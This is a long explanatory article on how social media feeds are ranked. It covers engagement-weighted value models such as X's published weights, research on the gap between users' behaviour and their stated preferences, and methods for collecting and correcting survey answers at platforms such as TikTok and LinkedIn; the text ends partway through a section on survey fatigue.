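# Ranking feeds by stated preferences, surveys and long-term value instead of engagement

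## How engagement ranking works

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform selects and orders separately for each user. The first feeds put the newest posts from followed accounts at the top. Most large platforms have since switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement. Engagement means actions a user takes on a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. Instagram and Twitter made the change in 2016 and Reddit in 2021 (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). Software estimates how likely a user is to take each action on each post, then puts the posts with the highest combined estimates first.

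Engagement is an imperfect sign of what people want from a feed, since they also comment on posts that annoy them. Platforms and researchers have therefore tried other ways to rank posts. They survey users, score the quality of posts, aim for benefits that appear only after months, let users write instructions in ordinary language, or have language models judge each post. Most of these methods can be added to the engagement ranking formula as extra terms.

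### From candidate to place in the feed

X, formerly Twitter, has provided the most detailed public view of a working system. It published code for its "For You" feed in 2023 and again in January 2026. On 13 August 2026 it added the working weights, as reported in the Russian trade press (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a request through that code, which its author read with the help of AI.

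Suppose a cyclist opens X, where an author she does not follow has posted a useful guide to adjusting brakes. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from the accounts she follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. It represents each user and post as a learned list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose lists best match hers. Part of her list is lasting, and part tracks her recent behaviour, meaning the last 128 posts she engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. If she has been liking posts about bicycles, the guide has a good chance of being among the candidates.

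Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions about how she will respond to the guide. They include the probability that she will like it, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author or report it, and the number of seconds she will look at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

The system then makes several adjustments. Because she does not follow the author, the guide keeps only 75% of its score. If the same author already has a post higher up, the second one keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. The system may also raise one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place. A further step thins out similar posts. Fifty posts remain. Visibility filters, which are stricter for posts from accounts she doesn't follow, remove some of these, and 35 reach the feed. The system adds ads last and can still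 reorder ordinary posts so that each ad has suitable neighbours.

Facebook's system is similar, as far as Meta discloses it. In its public explanation of Feed, as of March 2026, Meta says the system collects the available posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, draws on thousands of signals about them, and runs more than 100 prediction models whose outputs combine into a "relevance score". The system adds recommended posts and ads afterwards. Some of the models predict things other than engagement, such as whether the user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey. Some predictions count against a post, including the chance that the user will hide it, report it or react with anger. Meta sorts the models into three groups by how well they indicate value, but doesn't give their weights.

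### The value model

The formula that combines the predictions into one score is the value model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user will take the first action on this post, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives that action. An invented example with only two actions shows how much the weights matter. In it, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15.

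| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome post | 0.05 | 0.04 | (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65 |
| Useful guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.35 |

The quarrelsome post ranks well above the guide, even though the user is four times as likely to like the guide. More accurate predictions would not help, because the example already treats every probability as correct. Lowering the weight on comments to 5 would make the two posts tie, and lowering it further would put the guide first.

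X has weighted replies against likes at ratios both lower and higher than the one in the invented example. Its August 2026 configuration gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, a ratio of ten to one. In the version Twitter released in 2023, the ratio was 54 to one, based on figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a commentary from a research centre at New York University. If only likes and replies counted, the quarrelsome post would rank higher under either version.

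Some of the weights are negative, and these can matter a great deal. X's weight for a report was −234. With the August weights, likes and replies give the quarrelsome post a score of 0.225 and the guide 0.15. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report the quarrelsome post, its score drops to just under zero. The size of that weight led people to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, and does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Rare actions need large weights because their small probabilities would otherwise barely affect the score.

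Platform staff choose these weights and keep changing them. For original posts between users who follow each other, X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20, to favour posts from friends that the user seems likely to answer. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted in 2023 that the published file had already changed once since its release. One user, Mick, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 by early December. Nobody has a settled method for finding the best values. Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments can test only a small part of the possible combinations, while data from ordinary use mix the effect of a weight with differences between users.

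### What platforms measure and what they maximise

Much of what outsiders know about these trade-offs comes from the workshop behind that 2024 paper. The organisers drafted 20 propositions about ranking, and 18 participants then spent eight hours refining them and looking for consensus. The participants came from seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. The paper sets out each proposition, what participants reported, and whatever public evidence the authors could find.

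The paper has clear weaknesses. Many findings are attributed only to "one platform" and come without data, so outsiders can't check them. Most of the public evidence comes from leaked internal Facebook documents, mainly from 2018 to 2022, and may not represent the rest of the industry. The paper also says at the outset that there is "much unrealized potential" in signals other than engagement. However, many of the participants had run these experiments themselves, and the paper does report disappointing results, such as finding no strong evidence that users return more often when a ranking is explained to them. Its findings are best treated as informed testimony, and they are more reliable where published numbers support them.

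The paper also supplies a vocabulary, which sorts what platforms measure into six kinds:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | A click, a comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of a post or publisher that does not depend on who is viewing it | A spam or toxicity score |
| Item-level survey | A question about one specific post or video | "Is this post worth your time?" |
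| User-level survey | A question about a person's overall experience, attitudes or wellbeing | "Rate your YouTube experience today" |
| User control | A setting that changes what the feed shows in future | "See less like this", blocking an account |
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | Daily active users |

Surveys and controls can be hard to tell apart, since both may use the words "see more" or "see less". A control is always available and is used only by people who care to use it, whereas an item-level survey usually goes to a random sample of viewers.

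Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which a platform can "maximise" something. The company as a whole has goals such as daily active users, revenue or a low share of views going to posts that break the rules. Each team has its own goals, typically over six to twelve months, and the platform measures progress against a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old system. Each change must pass a launch test before it goes live, usually an A/B test of one or two weeks in which the platform randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares clicks, views or quality. The lowest level is the ranking formula, whose terms are predictions about one user and one post.

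So the claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can be true of its formula but not of the company's goals. Success at one level can also undermine the goals at another. Suppose a team triples the weight on comments. Comments rise during the two-week launch test and the team meets its half-year target, but the following year some users tire of the arguments and leave. The company has lost users it wanted to keep, even though every measurement was accurate.

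### Comparisons with chronological feeds

Platforms rank by engagement because, in their own experiments, people use a ranked feed more than a chronological one. Several companies at the workshop reported that users they kept on chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years.

Public figures also show that people use platforms less when their feeds are chronological or partly so. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed, and their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a larger test during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Time spent fell by an average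 of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter kept a group of users on chronological feeds from 2016 onwards, and Bandy and Lazovich (2022) reported that they viewed about 38% fewer posts a day. The two Facebook tests differed in more than length, but the continuing decline in the first suggests that a two-week launch test would have captured only part of the effect. None of these public figures measures retention directly, so the evidence on retention is limited to what the workshop's participants said.

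*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect from an independent experiment. The researchers paid US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Some 82% of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The opposite switch, which Meta's 2020 experiment had tested, lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. These outcomes were self-reported, which makes them less precise than a platform's logs, so they do not contradict the companies' figures. The evidence on the size of the effect therefore still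 comes mostly from data that the companies hold.

Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons why these comparisons provide only limited evidence about engagement ranking itself. The ranked feed is the full production system, which uses many factors besides predicted engagement. The alternative is rarely purely chronological, because it usually keeps some quality filters and rules for variety. The tests also measure only the effects on viewers, not on the people who write the posts or on viewers' friends.

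The 2020 results show the first of these problems clearly. On the chronological feed, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The likely reason, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, is that Meta's ranking pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and the chronological feed lost that protection. Hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half. Because the experiment compared two whole products, such results cannot be attributed to the engagement terms alone.

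A chronological feed is also a weak baseline. It orders posts without regard to the reader's interests, so almost any competent personal ranking might beat it, including one built on survey answers or quality scores. The comparisons give a platform good reason to rank posts, but much less reason to choose predicted engagement over another basis for ranking. Showing that engagement works better would require comparing two ranked feeds. Time spent is also a kind of behaviour, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) points out that users' behaviour may differ from what they say they value.

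## Why behaviour can misreport what people want

Platforms that rank by engagement infer what people want from what they do. If someone watches cooking videos to the end, the platform concludes that she wants cooking videos. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. A stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. A reflective preference is what she would want after thinking it over, and nobody can observe it directly. Her behaviour and her survey answers are both only evidence of it, and either can be careless or carefully considered.

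### When the inference holds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out when a platform can safely treat engagement as a measure of benefit. The main condition is that the user decides deliberately, post by post, whether to continue. She then opens the app only if its posts are worth more to her than whatever else she could be doing, and leaves once she has had enough, so a longer session usually means a happier user. The posts must also be about equally valuable, because otherwise a long session may only mean that she took longer to find what she came for.

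In their example of a failure, a party guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the same mistake can affect a feed. Suppose impulse alone decides whether a user goes on to the next post. If each post has a probability c of leading her to another, she sees 1/(1 − c) posts on average. Suppose also that each post on feed A leaves her slightly worse off than doing something else would, while each post on feed B leaves her better off.

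| Feed | Chance of continuing | Average posts seen | Net value per post | Net value of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | −0.1 | −1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

A platform that compares session lengths will prefer feed A by five to one. The calculation leaves out the user's decision whether to open the app, which the full model includes. A user who could foresee a loss of 1 would stay away from feed A.

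### A user with two decision-makers

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into two decision-makers, called system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 looks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the chance that system 1 will keep the user there too long. The authors count system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants.

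Four quantities then determine what happens:

- p is the probability that a post triggers system 1, which the authors call "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each post, that system 2 is still interested. They call this the span.
- v is the average value of a post to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of what she could do with the same time elsewhere.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each is worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each of those costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

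posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app and both quantities are zero. The platform can observe the first quantity but not the second. Here are some invented values, with W at 1 and v at 1.6:

| Feed | p | q | Posts per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
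| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

The last two feeds produce sessions of the same average length, but one of them gives her no net benefit. If the platform raised p any further, she would stop opening the app, and engagement would drop from eight posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed with the highest engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. They suggest that this could explain why some very heavy users abruptly delete their accounts.

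Moreishness isn't always harmful, because people may also value the posts that grip them. If value rises fast enough with moreishness, the best feed for the user is somewhat moreish. Engagement and benefit to the user rise together up to that level of moreishness, but beyond it the benefit falls while engagement keeps rising.

According to the paper's central theorem, if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best one available, it is either more moreish, so that she keeps scrolling on impulse, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per post. The second possibility involves no impulse. Suppose a cyclist wants to fix her brakes, and each video she watches takes time worth 1 to her. If she watches two clear videos worth 4 each, her net benefit is 6. If she needs five videos worth 1.6 each, her net benefit is only 3, but a platform that maximises engagement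 will choose the five.

Another theorem gives the conditions under which engagement is a good target. Suppose that no available content has a moreishness above α, and that the average value of every kind of content is within β of some typical value v₀. Choosing the most engaging feed then costs the user at most

2β × (posts per session on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

If α and β are both close to zero, she loses almost nothing. So in this model, engagement might be a safe measure for one kind of content and a badly misleading one for another.

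### What a platform can learn from usage

A platform cannot tell from session lengths alone which kind of content it has. If a change lengthens sessions in an A/B test, it may have raised q, p or both. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this problem remains even if the platform wants only to benefit its users, which their model assumes. They point out that an independent browser extension that reranked the feed based on a user's activity would face the same difficulty.

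A platform could survey people about their satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. In the model, the gap between the intended and the actual session is p/(1 − p), so the platform can calculate p from it. But the platform should not simply minimise this gap, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

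Changes to the interface can also help distinguish interest from impulse. If a platform inserts a suggested break into the feed, people who are still interested will carry on, while those who were scrolling only on impulse will tend to leave. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than the viewing of science videos, that suggests the gossip is more moreish. Longer sessions are also a warning sign if fewer people are opening the app. But the designer has to assume something about how a break or autoplay affects impulse, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural data cannot supply that assumption.

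The model is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate p or q for any real platform. The model also assumes that users correctly foresee how much benefit a visit will bring, and that their past use does not change how much they want to use the app later.

### An experiment on habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested both of those points on real phones. Between March and July 2020, they studied about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. *Digital Addiction* defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app more today increases the desire to use it later, and a self-control problem, in which people use it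 more than they would have chosen in advance.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, or $2.50 for each hour given up. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Participants had forecast this carry-over quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, and cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn, yet they reduced their use by only about five minutes a day beforehand.

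To measure self-control, the researchers gave a separately chosen 60% of participants the option of setting daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day. Some people could override their limits immediately, others had to wait between two and 20 minutes, and others couldn't override them at all. Setting limits was optional, but 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the last weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although roughly half of that time went to other apps on the phone. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People would have little reason to give up money to restrict their own future choices unless they expected to make some they didn't want.

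The control group also underestimated its own future use by about 4%, even after the surveys had reminded people of their recent totals. This error is small, but it matters for the theory because someone who underestimates how long she will stay on an app may keep opening it for sessions that aren't worth having. A user in the Kleinberg model would never do that.

The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use. The authors estimated this by fitting a model to the experiment, treating the limits as removing all temptation. This gave a direct effect of 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. They then added the effect of habit. An extra minute of daily use in one three-week period led to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. In the long run, each minute of daily use therefore sustains about 0.49 minutes more, so the direct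 effect grows to 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or roughly 48 of 153 minutes a day.

The 16% reduction is firmer evidence than the 31%. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, as the paper acknowledges. The other assumptions mostly push the estimate down. For instance, the model assumes the limits removed all temptation, but people overrode them. Most of the alternative calculations in the paper gave larger effects.

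Users also differ widely from the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for roughly a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the first survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount.

The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits. Simply offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same data, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that short videos have since become much more prominent and that the study provides no direct evidence about under-18s. They also stress that people can overuse something and still gain from it. They put the annual loss from overuse at about $20.3 billion across all American social media users, and cite estimates that individual platforms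 provide benefits worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

For ranking, the larger limitation is that the experiment measured how long people used their apps, not which posts they wanted. Someone could spend too long on a feed even if its order suited her perfectly. The 2026 brief distinguishes features that make people want to allow themselves more time in future from features that make them want to restrict it. Both raise time spent, and the brief calls for research that separates them.

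### Newer tests

Newer experiments have examined related questions without repeating the whole design. *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large public university with an app that rewards students for staying off their phones in class. Students who used the app reported better focus, attendance and satisfaction. They also spent less time studying outside class, and the improvement in their grades was not statistically significant. The results support the idea that people can benefit from restraints on their phone use, but the study did not test social media feeds or estimate how much use people would rather avoid.

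People who set limits on themselves do not necessarily have a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that committed them to going to the gym. Many accepted and exercised more as a result, but some of the demand came from people who held mistaken beliefs or had no steady idea of what the contract was worth to them. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept limits in place for 12 weeks, whereas the gym study looked at a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. They also found that people who set the tightest limits tended to score higher on other measures of addiction and to want to cut down, so confusion is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

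### The case for trusting behaviour

This doesn't show that survey answers are more accurate. Someone can say "yes" to more foreign news without giving anything up, so her answer may describe the reader she would like to be, or the one she thinks the questioner would approve of. Watching a report from abroad, however, means giving up ten minutes she could have spent on something else.

Behaviour also covers everyone who uses the app, on every visit, while surveys cover only the few who reply. Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than engagement does. Behaviour can also capture tastes that people would struggle to describe. A user who says she likes cooking videos may not have noticed that she watches the ones about bread and skips anything with a loud soundtrack. A ranking system can learn these habits from a few weeks of logs, and no reasonable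 survey would include a question about them.

The time she spent is stronger evidence of what she valued if she was weighing how to use it. Ten minutes that she decided to spend on the report are good evidence that she valued it, while the same time spent drifting from one clip to another is much weaker evidence, although the log looks the same. More data does not help, because a million sessions on feed A in the invented example would measure very precisely how long people stay and would still favour the worse feed.

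Behaviour is not always impulsive, either. People set time limits and give up $4.20 to keep them. By the definition above, these actions are also revealed preferences, and they conflict with the scrolling that the limits were meant to prevent. A platform that wants to follow revealed preferences still has to decide which actions to count.

### When answers and behaviour disagree

The Phone Dashboard limits show how hard it can be to tell what people want when their plans and behaviour disagree. Applied to people's earlier habits, the limits they set would have cut their phone use by an average of 53 minutes a day across all apps. Their use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mostly because they overrode the limits. The usage log would look the same whether people meant what they had planned and then gave in to temptation, or made plans that were too ambitious and sensibly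 relaxed them when a friend wrote or a train was late.

Research on similar tools has the same ambiguity. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes earlier work on HabitLab, a tool that tries different ways of discouraging use. Its users tended to start with demanding ones and drift towards easier ones, but always hoped to go back. They may have lacked willpower, or they may have gradually learned how much restraint they wanted. A study by Reinecke and Hofmann, cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), found that more than half of social media sessions conflicted with other important goals. But someone may know that she should be working and still deliberately choose to take a break.

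Answers and behaviour can also differ without either being wrong, because people may answer about what they value in general but choose what suits them at the moment. A user may rate a documentary as well worth her time but watch comedy instead because it is eleven at night and she is tired. Both can also mislead. She may watch celebrity gossip out of habit and ask for opera out of vanity, when after some thought she would choose neither. Disagreement between answers and behaviour therefore shows only that a platform cannot treat them as measures of the same thing.

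Finding out which is closer to her reflective preference takes further evidence, such as what she chooses in advance when the choice costs her money, whether she leaves when a break interrupts her, or what she thinks of the evening a day later. But what she will pay depends partly on how much money she has, and in the morning she may undervalue the rest she needed the night before. Even a perfect measure of her reflective preference would not settle the moral question of whether a platform should follow it when she keeps choosing something else.

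## Collecting survey answers that can be trusted

A platform can use survey answers to correct what it infers from behaviour only if it knows whom it asked, how they understood the question, and how those who replied differ from those who ignored it. Ranking systems mostly rely on item-level surveys, because each answer concerns one post or video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used them.

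### Designing the question

The platform first decides which users to survey and which posts to ask them about. Suppose it shows a survey after a random 0.5% of video views. Someone who watches 200 videos a day will see about one survey a day, while someone who watches ten will see about one every 20 days. Because heavy users are overrepresented, the answers will describe the average view rather than the average user, which may be what a ranking model needs.

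Limits on how often people receive surveys can skew the sample the other way. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem at LinkedIn, where a member who has received an email survey gets no other for 30 days and can't get the same one again for 90 days. If LinkedIn invited a random selection of active members each day, most frequent visitors would soon be in a waiting period, leaving mostly occasional visitors to invite. LinkedIn therefore divides all members at random into more than 90 groups and invites one group a day, so each group's waiting period is over before its next turn.

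Surveys that follow a particular action, such as commenting, are more likely to reach people who do it often. If LinkedIn surveyed 1% of each day's commenters, someone who commented on 20 days in a month would have an 18% chance of being surveyed, and someone who commented once would have a 1% chance. LinkedIn instead considers each member only on the first day they comment each month. This gives every commenter the same chance, but most of the surveys go out in the first days of the month, so one unusual news story at that time can affect the results.

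*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line question that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows at the bottom of the screen: "Are you satisfied with this video?" It appears only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Users can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" while the video keeps playing, or ignore the question. The "Uncertain" option spares people without a clear opinion from inventing one. The delay gives people time to form a judgement, but it also excludes anyone who disliked the video enough to swipe away before the question appeared.

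The researchers checked the answers against behaviour. People engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called dissatisfying, which suggests that most people weren't tapping at random. This comparison can't show whether the answers are accurate when they differ from behaviour, which is when a platform would most need them.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can produce a different ranking. Several participants at the workshop had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Someone may think a report on a famine is good for the world, for example, without liking it. The participants had found the same when they compared asking users whether a post angered them with asking whether it would anger others. Asking about others can help when people are reluctant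 to admit something about themselves, but their answers are then partly guesses about other people.

Participants said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Being "worth your time" is a low bar, so a decent video and an excellent one may both get a 5. YouTube responded with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five options are favourable, which helps distinguish between good videos but leaves only one way to express a poor opinion. Netflix instead reduced its options, replacing five stars with a thumbs up or down, according to *Simple Surveys* (2019).

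Another way to stop answers bunching is to give people a fixed budget. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults divided ten coins among eight posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed, so nobody could give every post the highest score. But the coins show only relative preferences, because someone who disliked all eight posts would still have ten coins to divide.

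Earlier questions can also change how people use a scale. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants were interviewed about what they wanted from a feed before they rated posts. They liked the resulting feed more than an ordinary one, but their ratings of the ordinary posts indicated that the interview had made them harder to please. A platform that compared their raw scores with those of people who weren't interviewed would underestimate the improvement.

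### Correcting for who answers

Most people ignore surveys. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and users tap fewer than 2% of those prompts, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views. At LinkedIn, about 0.6% of members responded to a survey comparing two versions of its mobile app. So few answers make the results noisy, but a platform can reduce noise by running the survey for longer. Nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't, remains however many answers come in. Duan and colleagues express it this way, where r is the response rate:

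true average − survey average = (1 − r) × (nonrespondents' average − respondents' average)

At a response rate of 2%, the survey is therefore wrong by 98% of the difference between people who answered and people who didn't. That difference can be large. Among LinkedIn's American members, 0.96% of active job seekers answered, compared with 0.16% of everyone else, and the job seekers' net promoter score was 22 points higher. This score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a product at 9 or 10, minus the percentage who rate it from 0 to 6.

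If a platform knows how likely each person was to answer, it can correct for the difference. Take an invented app with 1,000 frequent users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 10% answer, and 1,000 occasional users, of whom 40% are satisfied and 2% answer. The platform gets 120 answers, and 88 of them, or 73%, are favourable. The true figure is 60%. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each answer by one divided by the probability that its author would respond:

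| Group | Answers | Favourable answers | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 100 | 80 | 1/0.10 = 10 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Occasional users | 20 | 8 | 1/0.02 = 50 | 1,000 | 400 |

The weighted result is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%, which matches the true share. Each occasional user who answered represents 50 people, 49 of whom did not answer.

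The same weights make the result less stable. If one more of the 20 occasional users had given a favourable answer, the estimate would have risen by 2.5 percentage points. Platforms can cap the weights to limit such swings, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 25, the result in the example would be 67%, roughly halfway between the raw figure and the true one.

Real platforms have to estimate each person's probability of answering. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, describes work on a Google recommender system where users answered about 2% of surveys. The researchers trained one model to predict both whether a user would answer and how satisfied she would say she was. They used the first prediction to weight the answers that trained the second, and capped the weights. In a live A/B test, unsatisfying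 engagement fell overall. It fell most among people who had answered surveys least often and rose slightly among those who had answered most often. This is roughly what one would expect if the earlier model had given too much weight to frequent respondents.

Weighting fails when satisfaction itself affects who answers within each group. Suppose the invented app has the same users, but the satisfied ones are now more willing to reply:

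| Group | Satisfied users who answer | Dissatisfied users who answer | Response rate | Favourable share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 88 of 800 | 12 of 200 | 10% | 88% |
| Occasional users | 14 of 400 | 6 of 600 | 2% | 70% |

The response rates are the same as before, so the platform applies the same weights. It now gets 1,580 out of 2,000, or 79%, although the true figure is still 60%. The platform can't detect the mistake from its data, because it doesn't know how satisfied the users who didn't respond are.

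Statisticians call such answers missing not at random, and they are probably common. In the Google data, response rates rose with satisfaction, and Christakopoulou and colleagues say that users tend to answer only when they feel strongly about an item. Their weights can correct for this only to the extent that the user's profile, the item and the setting predict those feelings. Duan and colleagues say they don't know how much bias remained after their correction, because measuring it would require another way to reach the people who hadn't answered.

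Random assignment in an A/B test doesn't solve the problem either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that a change to a product can also change who responds. A redesign that annoys users will look worse than it is if they answer the survey to complain, and better than it is if they leave before seeing the survey.

### TikTok's in-feed surveys

TikTok has published one of the fuller accounts of a working correction. *USM* (Unbiased Survey Modeling; Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys that appear between videos. The satisfaction survey asks users whether they liked a video they have just seen, and offers "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. If users answer "no" or "only for 18+", a second page asks why, with reasons such as sexually suggestive, disgusting, hateful, violent,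 spammy or uninteresting.

TikTok trains a model on the answers to predict how each user would respond to each video. The model estimates a separate probability for each relevant answer, such as "I don't like it" or "sexually suggestive". TikTok then adds these predictions as terms in its value model, alongside predicted likes, shares and follows.

A second model predicts the probability that a user will submit an answer. TikTok trains it on everyone who received a survey, whether or not they completed it, using information about the user and the video. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before. When TikTok trains the first model, it weights each answer by the inverse of this probability.

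The weighting made the first model better at telling favourable answers from unfavourable ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the user picked a given answer than to one where the user didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. For the satisfaction survey, the figure rose from 0.742 to 0.766, and among the quarter of users least likely to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. The predicted answer rates improved less consistently. In that quarter, the old model overestimated the rate of "inappropriate" answers by 57%, and the new one underestimated it by 30%. The tests cover only people who eventually answered, so they don't measure how well the model predicts the views of those who never do.

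TikTok then tested the changes on its live feed. The table gives the changes that Yu and colleagues report for each version:

| Version tested | Reports | Dislikes | Rated inappropriate in surveys | Rated sexual in surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved model design, without weighting | not given | −0.81% | −0.58% | −0.70% |
| Weighting for who answers | not given | not given | −3.53% | −1.44% |
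| Survey model after launch | −1.75% | −2.57% | −2.06% | not given |

The improved design also raised long-term retention by 0.01%. The largest reduction the paper reports, 3.9%, is for sexual content, and was measured after the researchers had also used the submission model to adjust the survey results. Any error in that model would therefore affect both the ranking and the measure of its success. The falls in reports and dislikes are more convincing because they don't depend on survey answers. But all the effects are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It is also slightly inconsistent, since its abstract gives reductions of 1% to 2.27% for reports and dislikes, while its conclusion gives about 1.5% to 2.3% for reports alone.

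The researchers acknowledge that some people answer at random, but their method doesn't address this. The problem matters most for rare complaints. Suppose 2% of videos are inappropriate, and 10% of respondents to a yes-or-no survey tap without reading. If half of those respondents tap "inappropriate", the measured rate will be 6.8%, and about three-quarters of the complaints will come from people who didn't read the question.

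### Fatigue, countries and gaming

Each survey takes up space that could have gone to a post or an ad. LinkedIn compared members who saw surveys in its app with members who didn't, and found that the surveys consistently lowered business metrics in the short term. The drop disappeared over the medium and long term as long as members had enough time between surveys.

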